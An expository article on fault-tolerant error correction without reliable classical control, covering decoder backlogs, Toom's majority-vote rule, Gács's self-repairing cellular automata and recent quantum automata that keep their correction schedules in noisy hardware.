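
A correct decoder can still be too slow. Errors keep occurring while it works, so the machine must keep measuring checks and storing the outcomes. The delay does little harm if the machine is only storing data, because the decoder can work out the corrections afterwards. But in a computation, some gates depend on earlier corrections. For example, if a qubit has had a bit flip, certain rotations must go in the opposite direction. The machine must wait before such a gate until the decoder has processed all the rounds of measurements so far, and more rounds arrive during the wait.

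Suppose a new round arrives every microsecond and takes 1.1 microseconds to decode. After one second, about 91,000 of the million rounds are still waiting. This backlog grows steadily, but the delays in a computation grow much faster. If ten rounds are waiting when the machine reaches the first gate that must wait for decoding, decoding them takes 11 microseconds, during which 11 new rounds arrive. Decoding those before the next such gate takes 12.1 microseconds, and each later wait is at least 10% longer than the one before. The hundredth wait lasts about 0.14 seconds, the two-hundredth more than half an hour and the three-hundredth about ten months. Such a slowdown would cancel any advantage a quantum computer has over an ordinary one.

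If decoding took 0.9 microseconds per round instead, the decoder would catch up a little during each wait and the delays would stay bounded. A constant delay, such as signal travel time in a cable, is also much less serious, because it adds the same amount to each wait as long as the decoder processes rounds faster than they arrive.

Even a classical computer that never makes a mistake will eventually fall behind on decoding if its speed is fixed and the code keeps growing. Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lake (2024) note in *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* that the standard decoder for that code needs measurement outcomes from the whole machine, and that its worst-case running time grows as a power of the machine's width. Versions that divide the work among several processors still have to send information between them. Balasubramanian and colleagues add that backlogs caused by such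 global decoding are a growing problem in current devices.

### Letting the classical parts fail

In *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with cluster states*, Nielsen and Dawson proved a threshold theorem for a kind of quantum computer that depends on classical control at every step. The machine prepares a network of entangled qubits, called a cluster state, and computes by measuring them one after another. Each outcome is random and can leave an unwanted flip on the data. A classical computer tracks these flips with two bits, x and z, for each qubit in the simulated circuit. After a measurement with outcome m, the new x is z + m and the new z is the old x, with 1 + 1 = 0. The next measurement uses some angle α if x is 0 and −α if x is 1.

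If a fault changes x, the machine wrongly treats the simulated qubit as flipped or unflipped, which has the same effect as a bit flip on that qubit. The simulated circuit's own error correction can repair this flip like any other.

Nielsen and Dawson show that the noise in each simulated gate is at most about ten times the noise in a single physical operation. Their proof still works if the classical computations and the signals that pass on measurement results are noisy too, though this extra noise lowers the threshold. For example, if the simulated circuit tolerates a noise strength of 0.001 per gate and each gate uses ten noisy operations, the noise in each operation must stay below 0.0001. If the classical steps add the equivalent of five more operations, the limit falls to about 0.00007. They do not give a realistic threshold, because they consider the bounds from their proof far too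 pessimistic.

### Correction without measurement

The circuit in Nielsen and Dawson's proof needs no measurement until the final readout. It comes from a threshold theorem by Terhal and Burkard, in which quantum gates replace the classical computer. In Steane's code, for example, gates could write the results of the three checks onto three ancillas. Further gates would flip qubit 5 if the ancillas held 101, qubit 4 if they held 100, and so on. The machine would then discard the ancillas without measuring them and bring in fresh ones.

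Decoding now consists of ordinary noisy gates, so the theorem allows for decoding errors. A practical circuit would have to be more complex than this example, because one faulty ancilla could direct a correction to the wrong qubit. The construction increases the number of operations by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size, and it still depends on fresh ancillas.

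### An automaton in place of the central computer

Even without a classical computer, gates may have to bring together information from distant parts of the machine. Balasubramanian and colleagues' design for a quantum memory avoids this. It uses the toric code, which places qubits on the edges of a square grid whose opposite sides are joined. Where four edges meet, a check covers the four qubits on them. If a chain of neighbouring qubits flips, only the checks at its two ends fail. A decoder therefore has to work out which of the scattered endpoints to connect. If it connects the wrong ones, the errors and corrections can form a loop around the whole grid, which changes the stored data without causing any check to fail.

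In the automaton, small devices across the grid measure the checks and flip nearby qubits. Each measurement result travels only a fixed distance, and the device discards it after a fixed number of steps. The corrections use two simple moves:

- If the checks at both ends of an edge fail, the automaton flips the qubit on that edge, and both checks then pass.
- If one check fails, the automaton flips the two qubits on opposite sides of it. This rearranges the errors so that others can meet and cancel.

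A sequence of 48 steps built from these moves clears small errors from a patch three cells wide and pushes any remaining failed checks to the patch's corners. Larger versions of the same moves then treat each patch as one cell and work on patches 9 cells wide, then 27, and so on. Errors that survive at one scale can therefore cancel at the next. Below the threshold, the memory's lifetime grows exponentially with a power of the grid's width.

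The design is a proof of principle and far from practical. Simulations suggest a threshold of at most about 0.01%. The proof may need as many as 34 levels before the error rate is certain to fall, which means a patch about 17 million billion cells wide. Balasubramanian and colleagues consider this estimate very generous, and their tentative simulations suggest that two or three levels might be enough.

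The automaton needs no central processor and no error-free record of past measurements. An earlier decoder by Harrington also used local signals, but it stops being fault-tolerant if errors affect the classical bits it stores. The new design gives each site a reliable read-only memory that specifies its move at each step, and the number of bits in this memory grows with the logarithm of the grid's width. A designer can compute the instructions once, before the machine starts, so no later computation can corrupt them. The proof still assumes that the instructions stay intact and that all sites update at the same time.

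A three-dimensional version stacks many toric codes in layers and moves their stored states from one layer to the next. Each layer repeats one step of the original schedule, so the instructions stay fixed over time but still differ from place to place. The plan for error correction is therefore built into the machine's layout. A quantum automaton proposed in 2026 needs no external schedule.

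## How does Toom's rule keep a bit with no controller?

*Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi, 2026) proposes a quantum automaton that keeps its correction schedule in the grid itself, where noise can damage it. The automaton protects that schedule with a voting rule that the mathematician Andrei Toom devised in the 1970s. Each site adopts the majority entry among its own and those of its northern and eastern neighbours. Toom was the first to prove that a uniform grid of unreliable cells can preserve information with no controller, and this rule is his best-known example.

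### The bit-memory problem

Every cell of a cellular automaton holds a 0 or a 1. Someone sets all the cells to 0, or all to 1, and then leaves the grid alone. Each update of a cell goes wrong with a small probability, and the faults never stop. The update rule must let an observer tell, at any later time, which value the cells started with. Gács (2018), in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, makes this precise by requiring every cell to hold its starting value with a probability above, say, 2/3 at all times.

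No finite grid can keep a bit forever. If each cell of a 10 × 10 grid flips by mistake 1% of the time, all 100 cells flip together about once in 10²⁰⁰ steps, which turns a stored 0 into a stored 1. The theory therefore deals with infinite grids, or with how quickly the time a finite grid can keep a bit increases with the grid's size.

A noisy grid is ergodic if every starting state leads to the same long-run probabilities, and non-ergodic if some difference between starting states lasts forever. If the infinite version of a grid is ergodic, the finite versions lose all information about their starting state within a time that does not depend on their size, so adding cells does not help them store a bit for longer.

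### Why voting fails on a line

The obvious rule for a row of cells, that each takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, corrects a single wrong cell but not two or more adjacent ones. For example, 00100 becomes 00000, but 001100 stays as it is. Each 1 has another 1 beside it, and each 0 next to the 1s has another 0 beside it, so they all keep their values by two votes to one.

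New faults then move the island's ends. A fault in the last 1 shortens the island, and a fault in the 0 beyond it lengthens it. If both are equally likely, each end wanders at random. New islands also appear wherever two neighbouring cells fail together, with probability p² at each step. Gács estimated in 1986 that the row loses all resemblance to its starting state after about 1/p² steps. For a fault rate p of 1%, that is 10,000 steps, however long the row is.

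He had no proof at the time, but Lawrence Gray published one in 1987. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) reports that Gray's proof covers every monotone rule for a row of two-state cells that take input only from their nearest neighbours. A rule is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. All majority votes are monotone.

### The rule and a worked example

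Toom's rule works on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell takes the majority of three states: its own, its northern neighbour's and its eastern neighbour's. If s(x, y) is the state of the cell in column x and row y, its next state is

majority of s(x, y), s(x, y + 1) and s(x + 1, y).

Suppose the grid should be all 0, but faults have left a 2 × 2 island of 1s. The following table shows what happens if no more faults occur.

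| Cell of the island | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-east | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North-west | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South-east | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South-west | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At step 1, the north-east cell changes to 0 because its northern and eastern neighbours are both 0. The north-west cell stays at 1 because its eastern neighbour is still 1, and the south-east cell stays at 1 because its northern neighbour is still 1. That neighbour is the north-east cell in both cases, so both cells change to 0 at step 2. The last cell changes to 0 at step 3. Cells outside the island never change, because each has at most one 1 among its three votes.

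A symmetrical vote, in which each cell takes the majority of itself and its four nearest neighbours, does worse because it never removes the island. Each cell in the island has three 1s among its five votes, and each cell outside has at most one, so no cell changes. Larger square islands also persist, because even a corner cell has two neighbours inside the square.

### Why every island disappears

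Toom's rule removes every finite island, whatever its shape. To see why, draw a right-angled triangle round the island, with corners at (a, b), (a + c, b) and (a, b + c). Its long side faces north-east. If no new faults occur, the triangle changes as follows:

- Cells on the long side have their northern and eastern neighbours outside the triangle. Both neighbours are correct, so they outvote the cell.
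- A cell just west of the triangle may have a wrong neighbour to its east, but its own state and its northern neighbour's are correct, so it stays correct.
- A cell just south of the triangle may have a wrong neighbour to its north, but its own state and its eastern neighbour's are correct.

The long side therefore moves inwards by one cell per step, and the other two sides never move outwards. An island that fits into a 100 × 100 square has c = 198 and disappears within 199 steps. The time depends on the island's width, not on how many cells are wrong.

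Toom also found a test for whether a monotone two-state rule removes every finite island of 1s. The test uses the smallest groups of voters that force the result to be 0 when they are all 0, with an imaginary rubber band stretched round each group. The rule removes every such island if and only if no point lies inside or on all the bands. Under Toom's rule, any two of the three voters can force the result, so the bands are the three sides of a triangle, which have no point in common. The five-cell vote fails the test because any three voters can force the result, and the centre lies inside or on every band round three of those cells. The three-cell vote on a row fails for the same reason. According to Gács, some monotone rules for a row remove all islands of 1s, and others remove all islands of 0s, but none removes both.

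### When faults keep coming

The triangle argument assumes that no new faults occur, but in a noisy grid they can occur anywhere at any time. Toom proved that a monotone two-state rule that removes all finite islands still keeps almost every cell correct if faults are rare enough. His theorem assumes the same limit on joint faults as Gács's 1986 proof, and it allows faults to favour one value.

*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) presents a simplified argument, based on work by Piotr Berman and Janos Simon, that traces each wrong cell back to its causes. A cell is wrong either because it has just failed or because at least two of its voters were wrong one step earlier. The same is true of each of those wrong voters, and so on back in time. This gives a tree of past events that explains the error, and since the grid started out correct, every branch must end in a fault.

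Triangles shrink as time runs forwards, so the branches of such a tree must spread apart as they reach further back in time. Widely separated branches cannot all end in the same fault, so a large tree must contain many faults. Gács shows that a tree with n faults needs at most 4(n − 1) connections, so each additional fault multiplies the number of possible trees by at most about 1.8 trillion. It also multiplies the probability of each tree by the fault rate ε. If ε is below 1 in 3.5 trillion, the total probability of all trees is less than 96ε, and so is the probability that any given cell is wrong, however long the grid has been running.

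The true error rate is much closer to the fault rate ε. A single fault disappears at the next step, while two faults among the same three voters produce one more wrong cell. When ε is 1%, about 1.03% of the cells are wrong at any time, which is the same error rate as for three copies and a faulty vote.

*A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (Gács and Reif, 1988) uses a different proof, which sorts faults by how closely they cluster. Most faults are isolated, and their effects disappear before another fault occurs nearby. Clusters take longer to clear but are much rarer, and clusters of clusters are rarer still. Each level of clustering slows the shrinking of the triangles a little, but the total slowdown is too small to stop it.

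These proofs show that a threshold exists, but they greatly underestimate it. Swart, Szabó and Toninelli give a much better bound in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (2025) than in *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022). They study faults that all push cells towards the same wrong value, which is the worst case for a monotone rule because a fault that makes a cell correct can never do harm later.

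| Fault rate up to which the method works | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10²⁸ | Gács and Reif's proof, for their three-dimensional machine |
| 1 in 3.5 trillion | Gács's simplified proof, for the same machine with infinite planes |
| 1 in 10 billion | Proof in *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* |
| 1 in 10 million | Berman's proof, as Gács and Reif report it |
| 1 in 12,000 | Swart and colleagues' proof |
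| About 5% | Charles Bennett's simulations, as Gács and Reif report them |
| 5.3% | Swart and colleagues' simulations |

Even the bound of 1 in 12,000 is more than 600 times lower than the value from simulations.

### Noise that favours one value

The shape of the vote matters most when one kind of error is more common than the other, as is often the case in real devices. When both kinds are equally common, the five-cell vote seems to remove islands. Simulations suggest that a square n cells wide disappears in about n² steps, although nobody has proved that the grid keeps its bit.

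Gács and Reif compare this process to surface pressure. Faults round off the island's corners, and the vote then pulls the curved boundary inwards. Larger islands have less curved boundaries, so the pull is weaker, and the boundary of an island n cells wide moves in by about 1/n cells per step. Biased noise pushes the boundary outwards at a speed that does not depend on n. If that speed is 0.01 cells per step, for example, islands wider than about 100 cells grow, and the noise will eventually create one. Under Toom's rule, the long side moves in by one cell per step whatever the island's size, so a small bias slows it down but can't reverse it.

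This seems to contradict the Gibbs phase rule, a principle of physics that normally allows a system of locally interacting parts only one stable phase. The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, obeys the phase rule. At low temperature and with no magnetic field, it can stay magnetised in either direction, but the slightest field makes one direction unstable in the long run, because islands magnetised the other way form and grow. By contrast, *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) finds that Toom's rule has two separate long-run states at low noise for any bias, and only one at high noise.

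Bennett and Geoff Grinstein explained the difference in 1985. The phase rule depends on free energy. The phase with the lower free energy is more stable, and a small bias lowers one phase's free energy below the other's. But free energy is well defined only for reversible systems, in which every change happens as often as its opposite once the system has settled. Toom's rule is irreversible. It removes an island from the north-east, but the noise does not rebuild the island by the same steps in reverse.

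Bennett answers an objection to this explanation in *Resolution of Toom's rule paradox*. The objection is that the whole history of a two-dimensional grid can be treated as a single three-dimensional system in equilibrium, with time as the third dimension, and that system does have a free energy. The answer is that the probabilities of all possible next states must add up to 1, which forces the free energy of both stable phases to be exactly zero whatever the bias, so neither gains an advantage.

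Irreversibility alone is not enough, since the five-cell vote is also irreversible. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) study majority votes in which all cells update together and each votes on some of the cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. They prove that such a vote keeps a bit under weak noise, including slightly biased noise, if and only if the voting group looks different after a half-turn, which is true of Toom's L-shaped group but not of the five-cell cross. Swart and colleagues prove that a grid keeps its bit even if each cell chooses at random, at every step, among three asymmetric groups that point in different directions.

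Pajouheshgar and colleagues also used machine learning to look for rules that are not majority votes, and 37 of 1,000 training runs produced one that keeps a bit. Each rule is a table with 512 entries, one for each pattern of the 3 × 3 block. To test how exact a rule has to be, they changed entries at random in two of the learned rules and one asymmetric vote. In each case, at least half of the altered rules could still shrink islands of both kinds until about 50 or more entries had been changed. The designer can therefore make quite a few mistakes in the rule. But every cell in these tests followed the same altered table throughout, so the tests don't show what happens when cells' rules change separately while the grid is running.

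### From a memory to a computer

In 1984, John Reif noticed that Toom's rule could also protect a computation. The starting point is a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of cells that would compute correctly if none of them failed. Some rows of this kind can run any program. The three-dimensional machine replaces each cell of the row with a whole plane of cells, which should all hold the same state. Each step has two parts:

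1. Every cell takes Toom's vote within its own plane. If all three voters differ, which is possible when cells have more than two states, it keeps its own state.
2. Every cell applies the row's rule to the results of the votes at its own position in its plane and in the two neighbouring planes.

Suppose the row's rule is to copy the state of the cell on the left, so data moves one place to the right at each step. If plane 4 contains a 2 × 2 island of errors, the vote removes one corner, and the other three errors move to plane 5. Only one error reaches plane 6, and none reaches plane 7.

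Most computations also spread errors, because a wrong state in one plane can affect three planes at the next step. But the row's rule never moves an error to a different position within a plane, so a single triangle that covers the positions of the errors in every plane still shrinks by one cell per step. The errors disappear as fast as they would in a plain memory.

The planes can be finite, with each plane's northern edge connected to its southern edge and its eastern edge to its western. If the original row has K cells and runs for T steps, the number of copies of each cell in Berman and Simon's improved version is proportional to log²(KT). For 1,000 cells and a million steps, log²(KT) is about 900 with logarithms to base 2, and a computation 1,000 times longer raises it to about 1,600. Von Neumann's circuits need fewer copies, proportional to the logarithm rather than its square, but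 they depend on long wires that never fail.

The machine takes one step for each step of the original row. Setting it up only requires copying each input symbol across its plane, and almost any cell in a plane shows the correct result at the end. But the machine needs three dimensions, a way for heat to escape from every cell, and a common clock. Cook, Gács and Winfree (2008), in *Self-stabilizing synchronization in 3 dimensions*, point out that the design works only if something outside it provides the common clock. The memory alone does not need a common clock, since Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule still keeps a bit when each cell updates at random times.

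## How does Gács's automaton repair its own organisation, and what does it still rely on?

Toom's rule needs a grid of at least two dimensions, and the computer based on it needs three dimensions and a common clock. In 1986, Gács published the design of an automaton that computes reliably in a single row of cells. In a longer paper, published in a journal in 2001, he also removed the common clock. Both designs use a far more complicated rule than Toom's. Cells form blocks, which form larger blocks, and so on, and the cells must keep repairing this organisation while they use it.

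### Why a row is harder than a grid

Suppose a row should contain only 0s, but faults have left an island of a thousand 1s. The island's left end has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and its surroundings would look the same if the 1s were correct and the 0s were the island. The boundary should move right in the first case and left in the second, but nothing nearby shows which case applies. A grid avoids this problem because every island, whether of 0s or 1s, has a north-eastern edge where Toom's vote can remove cells.

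In 1978, Gács, Georgii Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin found a rule that removes every finite island from a row by carrying information from one end of the island to the other. But nothing protects this information on the way, so the rule works only while no new faults occur, as Gács later pointed out. Gács also reports a proof by Kihong Park that noise makes a row following this rule lose the information about its starting state, at least if the noise strongly favours one value.

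The positive probability conjecture stated that an infinite row of cells, whatever rule its cells follow, loses all information about its starting state over time if every cell has some chance of entering any state at any step. If this were true, adding cells to a finite row would not help it store a bit for longer.

### Tsirelson's hierarchy in the rule

Tsirelson's 1977 one-dimensional memory can hold a bit indefinitely. It does not contradict the conjecture, because its rule varies with position and time step.

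In a simplified version of such a design, cells could form groups of three, with each group taking a majority vote at most steps. At every tenth step, three neighbouring groups compare results, and any group that disagrees with the other two changes its value. Sets of nine cells do the same less often, sets of 27 less often still, and so on. An island that fills a whole group survives the votes within that group but is outvoted when the groups next compare results.

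Each cell must take part in the right vote at the right time. In Tsirelson's design, the rule itself specifies which vote each cell joins and when, so no fault can change this information. In effect, every cell has error-free access to its position and the time.

### Colonies

Gács started from suggestions by Kurdyumov which, Gács writes, were too tentative for most researchers to take seriously. He kept the hierarchy but gave every cell the same rule at every step. The rule therefore no longer contains the map and the clock, so the cells have to store them.

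A colony is a block of Q neighbouring cells that together act as one larger cell. The colony needs a work period of U steps to carry out one step of the larger cell. Each small cell's state has several parts:

- an address, which is the cell's position in its colony
- an age, which is the number of steps since the work period began
- a share of the information that the colony stores
- space for messages and intermediate results.

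In one of Gács's examples, a colony has 31 cells of 12 bits each. Each cell uses five bits for its address in the colony and one for information. The information bits of the first 12 cells form the 12-bit state of the larger cell that the colony represents. Like any cell's state, this includes a five-bit address, which gives the colony's position in a supercolony of 31 colonies, or 961 cells.

Cell 8 of colony 17, for example, stores the number 8 but not the number 17. The colony's first five cells store 17 in binary, 10001, with one digit in each. No cell stores its full position among the 961 cells. The hierarchy can therefore have any number of levels, even though no cell has more than 12 bits.

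This example has no spare copies. A colony that can survive a fault stores the larger cell's state three times, once in each third of its cells. Its work period then goes as follows:

1. The cells take a majority vote among the three copies.
2. The colony receives the results of the same vote from its two neighbouring colonies.
3. From these three states, it computes the larger cell's next state and puts the result in the first third of a holding area.
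4. It repeats the first three steps for the second third and again for the last third.
5. At the end of the period, all the cells copy the held results into their information fields together.

A single fault can spoil at most one of the three copies, and voting in the next work period restores that copy if the period is free of faults. A fault can also change a cell's address or age, but the cell can recover the right value from its neighbours. For example, if its neighbours have addresses 6 and 8, its own must be 7.

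### Colonies of colonies

If several faults spoil two of the three copies, the colony computes with the wrong state, and no vote within the colony can correct it. At the next level, however, the whole colony is a single wrong cell. These larger cells form supercolonies, which store information redundantly and take votes in the same way. A supercolony can therefore correct a wrong colony much as a colony corrects a wrong cell, only more slowly.

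This arrangement is called self-simulation, because the automaton's blocks behave like cells of the same automaton. In the 1986 design, every level follows the same rule. In the 2001 design, colonies get larger from level to level, so the rules differ in their parameters, but one short program can generate them all.

Corrections also have to pass back down to the smaller cells. After a supercolony restores a larger cell's state, the colony representing that cell uses the state to correct its own members, a process called refreshing. To store a single bit, each colony copies the larger cell's bit into all its cells.

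The hierarchy has no perfect level at the top, so Gács's proof relies on higher levels working more slowly. Suppose someone reads a cell after a million steps. At some level, one step of a large cell takes more than three million ordinary steps, so that cell has not completed its first step and almost certainly still has its starting value. Each level below has the right value if the level above does, apart from a small probability of failure. These probabilities shrink so quickly that they add up to less than 1/3, however many levels there are, so the cell being read is right with a probability of more than 2/3. For a later reading, the same argument starts from a higher level.

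### Repairing damaged structure

Votes can repair information only if the cells agree on which colony they belong to and what step they have reached. Faults can destroy that agreement too. Gács distinguishes four kinds of damage:

| What faults damage | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One stored bit changes | The colony takes a vote among its copies |
| Structure, in a way that nearby cells can detect | A cell's address does not fit its neighbours' addresses | Conflicting cells become empty, and neighbours rebuild them |
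| The program for simulating the larger cell | A stored instruction changes | The cells store no such program, because it is part of the transition rule |
| Structure, in a way that nearby cells cannot detect | A complete colony appears in the wrong place | The next level treats it as a misplaced large cell and removes it |

To repair structure, cells first destroy what does not fit. Neighbouring cells quickly fill a small gap, using addresses and ages that match their own. A gap that does not close quickly grows until it has consumed the whole colony. This removes fragments that would block a new colony. Once the space is empty, a neighbouring colony can grow a new one there, cell by cell. The level above then restores the lost information, since it can tolerate the loss of one large cell.

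A misplaced colony is harder to deal with. Suppose colonies have 100 cells, and two occupy cells 100 to 199 and 200 to 299. Faults erase both and leave a complete new colony on cells 150 to 249, with a gap on each side. Every address inside the new colony fits the neighbouring addresses, and nothing at its edges shows whether it or the colonies beyond the gaps are misplaced. Gács compares such damage to viruses and cancer.

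Nothing could remove misplaced colonies without a rule that covers them, so Gács treats even these colonies as representing valid cells. The new colony represents a large cell that is half a width out of line with the others. The next level's rule covers such cells and can specify their removal, which the colony's own cells then carry out.

Gács's two-dimensional automaton of 1989 also consists of colonies that simulate larger cells, but there Toom's rule makes the repairs simpler.

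### How the error rate falls

A colony can repair one small burst of damage. The large cell therefore fails only if two separate bursts occur close enough together in space and time. If the probability of damage at one level is ε, Gács bounds the probability at the next level by

25(QUε)².

Here QU is the number of cells in a colony times the number of steps in its work period, and there are at most 25(QU)² pairs of places where two bursts could combine. The formula has the same form as the bound CP² for quantum codes nested inside one another.

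Suppose, for illustration, that every colony has 100 cells and a work period of 10,000 steps. An initial fault rate of 10⁻¹⁵ then gives the following bounds:

| Level | Ordinary cells per large cell | Ordinary steps per large step | Probability of damage per large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 2 | 100 | 10⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 6.1 × 10⁻²⁷ |
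| 5 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

The first levels gain little because 10⁻¹⁵ is not far below the break-even rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in this example. But the improvement factor is squared from one level to the next, so the bound falls by a factor of 40 at level 2, 1,600 at level 3 and about 2.6 million at level 4. With an initial rate of 10⁻¹³, the bound would rise to 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ at level 2 and keep growing.

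In one version of the 2001 design, the number of cells in a colony grows as the square of its level, and the work period grows as the fourth power. Each level is therefore somewhat more exposed to faults than the last, but the squaring of ε far outweighs this increase.

### What Gács proved

The first theorem in Gács's 1986 paper is that some rule for an infinite row of cells has two possible histories that differ in every cell at every step. If faults are rare enough, each cell almost always has the state prescribed by the history the row started with. The row therefore retains the information about which history it started with, and this result disproved the positive probability conjecture.

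Gács later explained that the two histories might be the same pattern, with one shifted along the row, in which case an observer would have to know a cell's exact position to read the bit. In the 2001 design, every cell shows the stored bit directly.

The second theorem from 1986 covers computation. Suppose that colonies have P cells and work periods of T steps, and that the original computation uses Pʳ cells for Tˢ steps. If the acceptable probability of error is δ, the number of levels needed is

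k = log(r + s + log(1/δ)),

rounded up. Each original cell then becomes Pᵏ cells, and each original step takes Tᵏ steps.

For example, with P = 100 and T = 10,000, a computation on a million cells for 10¹² steps has r = s = 3. If δ is about 0.1% and the logarithms are to base 2, four levels are enough. The machine needs 100 million cells for each original cell and 10¹⁶ steps for each original step. These factors are large, but they grow very slowly as the computation gets longer, and one more level would be enough for 10⁷⁶ steps.

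In general, both factors grow as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. Gács describes their product as close to von Neumann's redundancy, which is proportional to the logarithm. The 2001 paper shows that the machine can use a constant number of cells per original cell, but then needs more time. It also notes that even keeping one bit in a row of cells seems to require almost all the organisation needed for general computation.

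Neither paper claims that the design is practical, and few people have checked the proof in full. The current version of the longer paper is more than 150 pages long. Gács thanks Robert Solovay for finding important errors in an earlier draft and Lawrence Gray, one of the referees, for detailed discussions.

### Removing the common clock

The 1986 design still assumed that all cells update at the same moment. In the 2001 paper, Gács replaced this common clock with a method that he compares to a line of marching soldiers. Each cell keeps its current state, its previous state and a count of its steps, and follows two instructions:

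- If a neighbour is a step behind, wait.
- If a neighbour is a step ahead, use its previous state instead of its current one.

Neighbours are then never more than one step apart, and every cell goes through the same states as it would with a common clock. The order of the updates affects only the delays.

This works as described if the cells are perfect. Otherwise, faults can change the step counts too, so the automaton has to repair its own clocks. Gács proved that his one-dimensional design can do this when each cell's steps last between half a unit and one unit of time, apart from rare faults. In another version, every cell updates at random moments. Noise there only changes the rates at which cells switch between states, and these changes stay fixed, so the noise is milder than in the 1986 theorems.

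### Starting from a uniform row

The 1986 automaton needs a prepared starting state in which every level of the hierarchy already exists. The 2001 paper shows that a row can also remember a small amount of information if all its cells start in the same state. The cells then form colonies by themselves, these form larger colonies, and islands with different degrees of organisation spread and merge. Cells need nearly fair random bits to organise themselves this way, but not when the hierarchy exists from the start.

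There is a risk of losing the information before the hierarchy is tall enough. For an infinite row, Gács bounds the probability that a cell is wrong after t steps by a constant times

ε + min(t²ε, t^(−0.4)).

For ε = 10⁻¹⁵, ignoring the constant, this bound peaks at about 0.3% after about 1.8 million steps, then falls slowly towards ε as the higher levels form. Gács states a similar theorem for computations whose whole input fits into one cell.

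### A quantum automaton with no outside schedule

In a preprint first posted in January 2026, Dünnweber and colleagues adapted these ideas to qubits in two dimensions. Their automaton works without measurements, classical processing or an external schedule, all of which quantum error correction normally needs. Balasubramanian and colleagues had already designed a quantum memory without a central processor, but it kept a schedule in read-only memory that faults could not change. In the new automaton, every site follows the same rule at every step, and noise affects all the control information.

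Each site contains quantum data and classical control registers. A quantum code, nested inside itself over many levels, protects the data without measurements. The correct gate for a site depends on its place in its block and the current step of the correction cycle. The site stores these as three numbers, x, y and τ, which serve the same purpose as the addresses and ages in Gács's row.

Toom's rule protects these numbers. Neighbouring sites have different coordinates, so the vote first adjusts for the difference. Suppose a fault changes a site's x from 12 to 40. Its northern neighbour has x = 12 and its eastern neighbour has x = 13, which is adjusted to 12, so the two neighbours outvote the wrong value.

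Each block also stores a program that makes it behave like one larger site. Votes between matching places in neighbouring blocks repair this program. The larger sites follow the same rule as the small ones, so they correct errors too. This repeats at each level, up to the largest block that fits in the system.

It was not obvious that such a rule could exist, because larger blocks need longer coordinates and more complicated sites, which could in turn require even larger blocks. Dünnweber and colleagues show that the required block size grows only as a power of the logarithm of the sizes it depends on, so some finite size is large enough.

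They state a threshold theorem for the version in which all sites update together. Below some positive noise level, the remaining error in the system's data falls exponentially as the system grows. They do not estimate this threshold. The automaton can also carry out quantum computations, with extra space and time that grow as a power of a logarithm.

The version of the quantum automaton without a common clock has much weaker support. Its sites change at random moments in continuous time, and it uses the marching-soldiers method within limited neighbourhoods. Dünnweber and colleagues outline why the threshold argument should still work for one type of noise, but leave a formal proof to future work. So far, the quantum automaton has a threshold theorem only with a common clock, whereas Gács's classical automaton has one without it.

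They also left open whether a similar quantum design could work in one dimension. Douglas and Mghirbi (2026) claim a partial answer in *Undecidable quantum storage*. They describe a ring of sites that stores a qubit for a time proportional to the ring's length. A classical clock based on Gács's one-dimensional automaton sets the ring's correction schedule. Noise affects every part of the ring, including the clock. They call a similar clock in another design "protected", but only in the sense that error correction protects it. The ring repeats a fixed sequence of operations, so it still needs common timing.

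This guarantee is much weaker than the one in two dimensions, because doubling the ring's length only doubles how long it stores the qubit. The claim also needs checking, because it relies on another preprint for the clock's properties, AI systems assisted with the work, and a computer proof checker has verified only parts of the argument for rings.

In the preprint's main result, Douglas and Mghirbi construct fixed circuits with no noise threshold. As the noise rate falls towards zero, such a circuit keeps switching between ranges in which larger systems remember for longer and ranges in which systems of every size forget. The noise rate determines which computation the circuit runs, and some of these computations eventually erase the data. A designer therefore cannot assume that local error correction will work just because the noise is weak.

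### What the proofs still exempt from failure

Any cell in these automata can fail at any step, but the proofs still assume a fixed transition rule, a limit on joint faults, a way to remove heat, a prepared initial state (in most cases), and an outside observer who encodes the input and reads the output.

**The transition rule.** A fault can change a cell's state, but never the rule the cell follows. Gács's design depends heavily on this, because the rule contains all the instructions for voting, clearing damaged areas and growing new colonies. Gács protected the program for simulating larger cells by moving it from the cells' states into the rule.

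Dünnweber and colleagues partly relax this assumption. They keep the program in noisy registers and repair it by voting, but the update that reads and carries it out still never changes. For the simpler task of keeping one bit, Swart and colleagues choose voting groups at random, and Pajouheshgar and colleagues alter the rule tables. Both approaches allow some variation in the rule, but neither covers separate changes to individual cells' rules during a run. Gács wrote in 1986 that permanent failures might matter more in practice, but that nobody had studied them as generally. He expected many of his techniques to work for them too.

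Gács assumes, as in Toom's theorem, that the probability of faults occurring together at any k given places and times is at most pᵏ. Within this limit, he lets an adversary choose what the faults do. Dünnweber and colleagues also let faults in their quantum automaton influence each other through a shared environment, but they still limit the strength of the noise at each place and time.

The limit is very strict for large groups of cells. At a fault rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the probability that all 100 cells of a colony fail together must be at most 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. A power failure that wiped out a colony once in 10³⁰ steps would break this limit. The automaton might well survive it, since the next level can replace a lost colony, but the theorem does not cover this case. If a single event could hit the whole row, no number of levels would help.

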